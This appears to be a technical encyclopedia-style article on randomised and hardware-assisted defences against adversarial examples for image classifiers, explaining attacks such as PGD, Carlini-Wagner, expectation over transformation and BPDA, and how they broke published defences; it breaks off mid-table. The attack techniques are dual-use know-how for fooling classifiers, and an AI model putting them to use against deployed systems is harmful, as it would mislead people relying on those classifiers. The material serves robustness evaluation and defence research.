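# Hardware-assisted randomisation as a defence against adversarial examples

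## Adversarial examples and randomised classifiers

Hardware-assisted randomisation is a family of defences for machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into classes. They guard against attackers, who can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. If each run of the classifier is partly random, the attacker cannot know in advance exactly which computation it will perform on that copy. Software can supply the randomness, for instance by resizing every image at random before classifying it. The hardware versions use timing errors at low supply voltage, electrical noise in analogue memory, or an accelerator that leaves out part of the network at random.

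### How small changes add up

An image classifier takes a list x of pixel values, here between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes a number called a logit for each class. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. During training, a loss function measures how badly the classifier did on an image whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the classifier's probability for y. It is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

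Training calculates how the loss changes with each network weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation can be applied to the input pixels, giving the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker who has it knows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

An adversarial example is an image x′ that lies close to a correctly classified image x but that the classifier mislabels. "Close" means ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three norms for measuring this distance: L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of pixels altered. A common limit for small colour photographs is an L∞ change of 8/255,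 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. Real attackers need not respect any such limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) concedes this but argues that a classifier that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins with a linear classifier, which shows why changes this small are enough. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image has 10,000 grey pixels, every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat scores +2. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03. They darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount (assuming that no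 pixel is already too near black or white). Each change lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3, to −1, so the classifier outputs "dog".

In general the shift is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The shift grows with n even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about εm√n, or 0.03, which is a hundred times less. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise of a given size and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

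Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on real data with a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Adversarial changes of size ε = 0.25, which leave the digits easy to read, raised the error rate to 99%. They argued that neural networks inherit the problem because they consist largely of near-linear parts. The "fast gradient sign method", which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of digits. Training the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another.

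### The standard attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
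5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check the label.

In symbols, x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))), where Π is the pull-back in step 4. Repeating the steps matters because the gradient is a guide only near the current image, and it changes as the image changes.

A robustness figure always applies to a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one hardened network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 brightness steps. The network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) later reduced the accuracy of a network trained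 by the same method to 44.0%.

Mądry and colleagues had hardened their network by adversarial training, which runs the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss within the budget small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

PGD finds an approximate worst case for each training image, and the network then learns from that altered image. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10, so each weight update took about eight gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Even so, most of the strongest defences that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 were variations on this method.

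The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from the opposite end. Where PGD fixes the budget and raises the loss as far as it can, this attack fixes the goal, a wrong label t of the attacker's choice, and looks for the smallest change δ that achieves it. In its L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ ).

Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i. While another class has a higher logit than t, f is positive, and the optimiser can reduce it by raising t's logit relative to the highest of the others. Once t's logit exceeds the next highest by κ, f is at its minimum, and the optimiser can only lower the objective further by shrinking δ. The constant c, which is chosen by search, sets the balance between the two terms.

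The confidence parameter κ affects how well an attack tests a randomised defence. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the score for t equals the highest score among the other classes, so the altered image lies almost on the boundary between two classes. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that any further slight disturbance may then restore the right label. Noise inside the classifier is such a disturbance. Croce and Hein judged an attack called FAB unsuitable for testing randomised classifiers because the images it returns lie on or very near the boundary. Success against κ = 0 examples alone is therefore weak evidence that a randomised defence works.

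Raising κ moves the image deeper into the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tested the effect by creating examples on one digit classifier and trying them on a second, trained on different data. The share that also fooled the second network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was protected by defensive distillation, the attack needed κ = 40 to reach that rate. A high κ requires a larger change to the image, but the change need not be visible. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) shows a high-confidence example whose distortion is invisible to the naked eye.

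### Randomised classifiers and what the attacker knows

A randomised classifier is a function f(x; r) whose output depends on the input x and on a random draw r made at inference, when the trained network runs on a new input. The simplest kind adds noise to the pixels: f(x; r) = h(x + r), where h is an ordinary network and r holds one random number per pixel. Other kinds add r to the weights, or use r to select which weights to leave out.

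One way to use a randomised classifier is to run it once and accept the result. The same image may then get different labels on different runs, so an adversarial example works only with some probability. This is weak protection if the attacker can keep trying. An image that fools the classifier on 10% of runs will fool it at least once in 20 independent runs with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

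The other way is to run the classifier n times and take the majority label. Suppose there are two classes and a single run mislabels an altered image 40% of the time. The majority of 101 runs is then wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the attacker finds an image that a single run mislabels 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. As n grows, the scheme approaches a deterministic classifier that returns the most likely label. Voting therefore makes the answers more consistent, but it takes n times the computation and removes much of the unpredictability that the design was meant to provide. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a related scheme that replaces a trained network with several randomly perturbed copies of it.

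How well an attack or defence works depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's design, its weights and how the defence operates. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the label, and can often make only a limited number of queries. Without access to gradients, a black-box attacker can prepare examples on a surrogate, which is a copy or model of the target, and these may also fool the target.

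Security researchers normally design for the white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything but the key is public. For a randomised classifier, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box attacker as one who knows the distribution of r but not the draws. This attacker can still exploit the distribution, for example by averaging gradients over many simulated draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

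Carlini and colleagues consider it fair for the defender to keep the random draws secret, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Fresh randomness at every run meets both conditions. Their counterexample is a defence that adds one fixed random vector to every output. An attacker who knows the network can recover the vector by computing the original output and subtracting it from the observed one. A chip whose irregularities never change may be vulnerable to similar extraction.

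### Three scores

Studies of these defences report their results using three main measures. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel, usually among inputs it labelled correctly before the attack. Detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged by defences that try to detect them instead of labelling them correctly. It means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs flagged by mistake.

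If a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack turns 20 of those 80 into errors, robust accuracy is 60% when measured over all 100 images and 75% when measured over the 80, and the attack success rate is 25%. A detector that catches 15 of the 20 successful adversarial images has a detection rate of 75%, which is unrelated to the 75% robust accuracy. The detection rate doesn't cover what happens to the flagged images, which still have no correct label, or how many clean images the detector also rejects (the false positive rate). When Samavatian and colleagues injected errors into the VGG16 network at the highest rate they tried, the detection rate was high, but the false positive rate was 80%. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of detection rate against false positive rate as the rejection threshold varies.

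Reported scores can also mislead in other ways. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested only images that all its undefended networks had classified correctly, so those networks score 100% before any attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Athalye and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces one particular wrong label. An image given any other wrong label counts as neither a successful attack nor a correct answer, so the attack success rate and the accuracy no longer add up to 100%.

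Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because the result can change between runs. Croce and Hein average robust accuracy over five runs, and Xie and colleagues average over three. If every image independently survives each run with probability 90%, the average is 90%, but only 59% of the images survive all five runs. The average is the relevant figure if the attacker gets one attempt, and the lower figure is relevant if the attacker gets several.

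### Where the idea came from

Gu and Rigazio added noise to inputs and weights as early as 2014, as Potdevin and colleagues recount, but the idea spread with the random input transformations of 2017 and 2018. Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random size and padded it at random, which gave 12,528 possible versions of every image. They said the method needed no retraining and added almost nothing to the running time. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) included two randomised methods of rebuilding an image, but these required training the network on transformed images. Both approaches offered a way to avoid the heavy computation of adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 as difficult at the scale of ImageNet. By contrast, feature squeezing, a software defence that Samavatian and colleagues used for comparison, multiplied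 running time and energy by four, a heavy burden for a small battery-powered device. From about 2021, hardware designers tried to produce the disturbance in the chip itself, with less overhead. Early designs included Defensive Approximation, which uses deliberately inexact multipliers, and the 2-in-1 accelerator, which switches at random between up to twelve levels of numerical precision.

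## How randomness hides a gradient and how averaging recovers it

PGD can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, which means the classifier is robust on that image. It can also fail because the gradient steers the search away from an adversarial example that does exist. This second failure is called gradient hiding. The defence makes the attacker's gradient missing, wrong or noisy but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

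Let δ* be the most damaging change within the budget and δ_PGD the change that PGD returns. A robust classifier has a low L(x + δ*, y), whereas gradient hiding lowers only L(x + δ_PGD, y) and leaves L(x + δ*, y) high. An evaluator who runs only PGD measures only L(x + δ_PGD, y), so both kinds of classifier can get the same score.

Suppose the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section now rounds every pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels before it computes the score. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD's steps don't change the image. The old attack, which darkens or brightens each pixel by 0.03, still makes the classifier label the cat a dog, because a change of nearly eight levels survives the rounding.

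Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues called this effect "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They argued that an attacker can find the directions in which a model is sensitive without using its own gradient, for instance by using a surrogate model. In one experiment they trained a network on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. Examples built from the network's own gradient succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 39% for examples built on a surrogate. When they trained with changes of 0.3 instead, the two rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. Using a surrogate helped little in that case, as one would expect if the network were really robust, at least to this attack.

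### Shattered, vanishing and stochastic gradients

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily hides the gradient, and they distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. Numerical instability can cause them, but the usual cause is a step in the defence with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% at the same perturbation budget.

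Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003 and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, and a gradient scaled by either number is of little use for choosing a step.

Randomised classifiers belong in the category of stochastic gradients, which come from randomness at inference, whether that randomness is produced by software or by a chip. The attacker's gradient is correct for the draw r used to compute it, but the classifier will use a different draw when it labels the image. A change that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for another.

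### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy for stochastic gradients came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier would label "rifle" from any viewpoint. Their method, EOT, searches for one change that works on average over conditions the attacker cannot control, such as camera angle and lighting. An attacker on a randomised classifier likewise cannot control r. In 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier answered "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognised a turtle twice.

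The same idea applies to any randomised function, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The attacker wants to raise the average loss

J(x) = E_r[ L(f(x; r), y) ].

Suppose r can take a finite number of values, each with probability p(r), as when a defence picks one of several image sizes. Then J(x) is the sum over r of p(r) · L(f(x; r), y). If the probabilities do not depend on x, the attacker can differentiate the sum term by term:

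∇ₓJ(x) = Σ_r p(r) · ∇ₓL(f(x; r), y) = E_r[ ∇ₓL(f(x; r), y) ].

The gradient of the expectation is therefore the expectation of the gradient. For continuous noise an integral replaces the sum, and the result still holds if the loss is reasonably smooth in x. The attacker estimates the right-hand side from m draws:

ĝ = (1/m) · Σ_j ∇ₓL(f(x; r_j), y), with j running from 1 to m.

PGD then proceeds as before, with ĝ in place of the ordinary gradient and with new draws at every step.

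Reliably recovering the sign of a gradient can take hundreds of draws. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging m draws divides the standard deviation by √m. With 100 draws the standard deviation is 0.1, and the average has the right sign about 84% of the time. With 400 draws it is 0.05, and the average has the right sign about 98% of the time.

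PGD under the L∞ norm uses only these signs. In the cat example, without the rounding and with the same ratio of gradient to noise at every pixel, an attacker with every sign right lowers the score by 3. With 54% right and 46% wrong, most of the changes cancel and the score falls by about 0.24, far less than the 2 needed to change the label. With 84% right, it falls by about 2.05, which is just enough.

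The number of draws an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so a defender who makes the noise ten times larger forces the attacker to take a hundred times as many draws for the same odds. But the same noise also disturbs the classifier on clean images.

An approximate model of the distribution of r may be enough for the attacker. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues could not reproduce real lighting, camera noise and printing errors exactly, so they averaged over a rough model of them, and the printed objects still fooled the classifier. An attacker targeting a noisy chip could try the same with a model of the chip's noise. However, EOT can find only adversarial examples that exist, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. Besides hiding gradients, randomness can therefore make a classifier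 somewhat harder to fool even for an attacker with perfect gradients.

The strength of the attack depends heavily on how the attacker averages. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a defence that applies a random series of image transformations in random order. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ordinary EOT lowered the defence's accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%. Using the same order for every draw within a step lowered it to 51.4%, because the gradient varied less from draw to draw, although it was slightly biased. Their full attack computed the loss from the averaged outputs, instead of averaging the losses as ordinary EOT does, and added a form of momentum that carries earlier steps forward. It lowered accuracy to 6.3%. They also found that single draws agreed in sign with the average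 more often in the stronger attacks.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, found images whose predicted label varied when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. An attacker who stops at the first wrong answer may count a chance error on such an image as a success, and so underestimate the defence.

### Backward-pass approximation

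Averaging helps only if each draw has a usable gradient. A defence that adds random noise and then rounds has a zero gradient on every draw, so the average is zero too. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that EOT handles only differentiable transformations.

For the other steps, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In a gradient computation, the forward pass runs the classifier and stores the intermediate values, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of the steps, from the loss back to the pixels. BPDA keeps the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the troublesome step g with a smooth function that has nearly the same output.

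For rounding, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, since a rounded pixel is almost equal to the original. The identity has derivative 1, so the attacker uses

∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

This special case is called the straight-through estimator. For the rounded cat image, the gradient with respect to the rounded pixels is the list of weights. The attacker uses this list as the gradient for the original pixels and recovers the old attack exactly.

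Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well would mean attacking a different classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack then failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, though, so the attack often needs more steps.

A poor stand-in can make a weak defence look strong. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on Barrage of Random Transforms, a defence that chains together many random image operations. To attack it, its designers had trained small neural networks to imitate the operations and used them on the backward pass. When Sitawarin and colleagues replicated this attack, it left 52.3% accuracy. Using the identity function instead left 36.5%, and using exact gradients where they existed and the trained networks elsewhere left 25.2%. One reason the imitation networks did poorly is that each of their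 output pixels depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and enlarging an image can move pixels much further.

Against a step T that is both random and non-differentiable, an attacker can combine the two methods. Hill and colleagues write the combined gradient, with the identity as stand-in, as

ĝ = (1/m) · Σ_j ∇_{z_j} L( (1/m) · Σ_i f(z_i), y ), where z_j = T(x; r_j).

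The attacker passes m copies of the image through the real defence, averages the outputs, computes the loss once and finds its gradient with respect to each transformed copy. The attacker then uses the average of these gradients as the gradient for the original image. Hill and colleagues used this combined attack on their own defence, which cleans an image through 1,500 small noisy updates before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, the defence's robust accuracy was 78.9% against an attack that ignored the cleaning and 54.9% against the combined attack. The 54.9% is best read as an upper limit, because the combined attack computes gradients as if the 1,500 updates left the image unchanged, which is a crude approximation.

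An attack on a hardware defence may need both methods because an analogue chip's noise changes between runs, its converters round the values entering and leaving the memory array, and a chip built for inference performs only the forward pass. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, faced these problems when they attacked an IBM chip that stores weights as electrical conductances. The programmed conductances differ from the intended weights, so the researchers estimated each layer's effective weights Ĝ from recorded inputs x_b and noisy outputs ỹ_b, choosing the Ĝ that minimises Σ_b ‖Ĝx_b − ỹ_b‖₂. They then ran the forward pass on the chip and the backward pass on a software copy with these weights, using straight-through estimators for the non-differentiable parts. Fitting the weights to many measurements averages out some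 of the noise, but each forward pass still has fresh noise, whose effect an attacker could reduce by repeating the pass and averaging the outputs.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tested their methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on gradient hiding. The attacks circumvented six of these completely. They only partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN, which rebuilds an image with a generative network before classifying it and kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The other two defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it.

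Three randomised defences were among the six that failed completely.

Stochastic activation pruning sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from a single draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each one. Because the odds depend on the image, this average is not the exact gradient, but it was good enough to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

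Xie and colleagues tested random resizing and padding against an attack that averaged over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. The classifier still correctly labelled 32.8% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack. They dismissed averaging over many more patterns as computationally impossible. An attack that uses a fixed set finds a change suited to those patterns, and that change may fail on others. EOT draws new patterns at every step, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

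The third case was the pair of image-rebuilding methods from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. One drops random pixels and fills them in, and the other replaces small patches with patches from clean images. Both are random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget considered in the original paper.

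By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defences included some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen that they examined, using only known techniques. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each defence needs its own adjustments. Adding EOT to a standard attack therefore does not prove that the test was thorough.

### Attacks that average across steps

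For several years researchers assumed that ordinary PGD fails against randomness and needs EOT to succeed. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by repeating five published attacks with one draw per step. They counted the gradient computations used to attack each image, which is the number of steps times the number of draws per step.

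| Defence | With EOT: gradient computations | Attack success rate | Without EOT: gradient computations | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

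The k-winners-take-all defence is deterministic. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the gradient change abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the gradient by averaging over random points near the image. The detector adds noise to an image and checks how its outputs change.

The amount of adjustment varied by defence. For stochastic activation pruning, Gao and colleagues only switched off the averaging. For random resizing, they also cut the number of steps from 1,000 to 200. Evidently a single draw gave a far better gradient there than in the example with 54% odds. Random cropping needed smaller steps, and the last two defences needed more steps as well as smaller ones.

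Many small steps can replace averaging because the noise cancels across them. For the pixel with a true gradient of 0.1 and noise of 1, an attacker can replace one step along the average of 400 draws with 400 steps of 1/400 the size, each along a single draw. As long as the true gradient barely changes on the way, the pixel ends up in the same place, because the small steps add up to the one averaged step. PGD usually steps by the sign alone, which is slightly less reliable. On average, 216 of the 400 steps then go the right way and 184 the wrong way, for a net gain of 32 steps with a standard deviation of about 20. After all 400 steps, the pixel has moved in the right direction about 94% of the time, compared with 98% for averaging first.

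The steps must be small because the attack pulls each pixel back into the budget. If one step can carry a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other, its final position depends only on the last draw, and the odds return to 54%. Correspondingly, Gao and colleagues found that PGD did better with small steps when it used single draws and with larger steps when it used EOT.

A result from optimisation theory that Sitawarin and colleagues cite supports this. For smooth, convex problems, the error after T steps with gradient noise σ is of the order of 1/T + σ/√T. Averaging m draws at each step replaces σ with σ/√m, so the noise term becomes σ/√(mT). For a given σ, this term depends only on the total number of gradient computations, mT, regardless of how the attacker divides them between steps and draws. Neural networks are not convex, so the result is only a guide for them.

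EOT helps when the noise is strong enough. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixels on the 0-to-1 scale. With 1,000 gradient computations, an attack aiming for a particular wrong label succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps that each averaged 10 draws, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps of one draw. With half as much noise, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. The defender must train the model to tolerate stronger noise, however, and Gao and colleagues found that this training weakens the protection. They see a clearer benefit from randomness against an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries.

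Some designers still count the extra computation that EOT requires as protection. *MOAT* (2026), a defence for vision transformers, combines random resizing with rounding so that an adaptive attacker must do more computation. Athalye and colleagues rejected this reasoning in 2018, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the classifier more robust. The 200 gradient computations in the table also make it doubtful that random resizing forces an attacker to use EOT.

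A fairer test averages several draws per step and runs for many steps. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports PGD with five draws per step against a randomised defence on CIFAR-10. Five draws would raise the odds in the pixel example only from 54% to 59%, but 100 steps use 500 draws in total. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 79.8% after 10 steps, 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100.

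## Random changes to the input

Random resizing seemed strong at first because early tests used attackers who ignored it or prepared for only a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. An iterative attack such as PGD fits its changes closely to one network and one grid of pixels. If the defender resizes the image slightly before classifying it, the altered pixels no longer line up with the parts of the network that the attacker was exploiting, and the attack loses much of its effect. The network can still recognise what the resized image shows.

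### Resizing, padding and cropping

The defence by Xie and colleagues takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, picks a size r from 299 to 330, resizes the image to r by r, and places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. An image of side r fits in (332 − r)² positions, which adds up to the 12,528 versions mentioned earlier over all 32 sizes. The networks still recognised between 97.3% and 99.3% of the clean test images.

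A Carlini-Wagner attack that did not account for the defence reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, to 0%. When Xie and colleagues passed the same altered images through random resizing and padding, accuracy was 96.9%. The defence was less effective against the one-step attack, probably because a single step is less closely fitted to the network's details. With ε = 10 brightness steps, accuracy under this attack was 33.0% without the defence and 52.4% with it. Xie and colleagues therefore added adversarial training, which works well against one-step attacks. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, the combination ranked second in the defence track. It scored 0.924, while the adversarially trained network on its own scored 0.773 and came 56th of 107.

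In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues also tried random cropping and rescaling. The version that attackers later tested takes 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from the image, classifies each one and returns the majority label. When Gao and colleagues attacked this defence without EOT, using a single random square at each step was enough, even though each square covers only 9% of the image. The squares overlap, and together they cover the whole image many times.

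### The barrage of random transforms

After simple transformations failed, designers tried more randomness. In 2019 Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which draws on 25 transformations. For each image, BaRT selects several, applies them in random order and gives each a random strength. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) sorts the 25 transformations into ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising.

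The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the number of possible combinations of transformations makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare. There are n!/(n − k)! ways to choose k transformations out of n in order. For 5 out of 25 that is about 6.4 million, and for 10 out of 25 about 12 trillion, before counting their random strengths.

The number of random draws an attacker needs to estimate the average gradient depends on how much the gradient varies between draws, regardless of how many different changes are possible. A random rotation has infinitely many possible angles, but when Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees either way, 50 steps of PGD with one draw per step had a 100% success rate.

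BaRT disturbed gradients far more than a rotation does. Raff and colleagues reported robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times that of adversarial training, and their tests included an attack combining EOT and BPDA. The defence remained unbroken for three years. In November 2022, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* still listed it among the few defences that had withstood tailored attacks, citing 29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

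By then Sitawarin and colleagues had broken BaRT with the attack described earlier, which uses exact gradients wherever a transformation has them. They had to rebuild it because its code was not public. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack reduced their copy's accuracy on Imagenette from 88.1% to 25.2%.

To test whether Raff and colleagues had chosen their transformations badly, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence of this kind they could. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and searched automatically for the strengths and probabilities that gave the highest robust accuracy. This defence kept 70.8% accuracy against ordinary EOT and 6.3% against their full attack.

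The full attack averages the outputs and uses momentum. It also increases the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one, and gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. Accuracy fell only to 23% with momentum but the old EOT loss, and only to 51% with the new loss and the gradient weighting but no momentum.

Accuracy was still 85.5% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's widely used set of four attacks, even with EOT added. AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, and with a randomised classifier that mistake may result from one unlucky random draw. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a random transformation is an effective defence.

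On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy under attack, in line with the figure quoted for BaRT. A deterministic network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.3%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Adding adversarial training to the random transformations raised accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. The new attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength, and Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 during training.

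Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, later attacked four ImageNet networks defended by BaRT, using PGD, EOT and BPDA. Their accuracy fell to between 5% and 11% at a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

### Invariance

Gao and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. Write t(x; r) for the transformed image and F for the classifier behind the transformation. F is invariant to the transformation if

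F(t(x; r)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw r.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A transformation that the classifier has not learned to handle disturbs it. This can spoil an attack, but it also causes errors on clean images.
2. To recover the lost accuracy, the defender retrains the classifier on transformed images, takes a majority vote over many draws, or does both.
3. Both remedies work by making the classifier more nearly invariant.
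4. A fully invariant classifier gives an adversarial example x′ the same label with or without the transformation. Whatever fools the undefended classifier then fools the defended one.

The fourth step follows from the definition. The third is more open to doubt, because the definition covers every input, while retraining uses ordinary images. A classifier might learn to ignore the transformation on ordinary images but still react to it on adversarial ones, which would give it both accuracy and protection. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a goal for future defences.

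### A worked example with two Gaussians

Gao and colleagues show the trade-off exactly using a model in which each input is a single number x. The two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common, and x is normally distributed around y with variance 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker may move x by at most ε, here 0.5, and always moves it towards the other class.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The undefended classifier is right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of inputs. It stays right under attack if x is more than 0.5 on the correct side of zero, which has probability Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. Robust accuracy among inputs classified correctly without an attack is therefore 69.1 / 84.1 = 82.2%.

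The defence adds a random number r with mean 1 and variance 1. The mean represents the systematic shift that real transformations cause; for example, blurring makes every image softer. This moves the class centres to 0 and 2 and raises the variance around each to 2. A classifier that keeps its boundary at zero gets only half of class −1 right, but 92.1% of class +1.

Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the new centres. A majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier.

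| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct before and after attack, share of all inputs | Robust accuracy among inputs first correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
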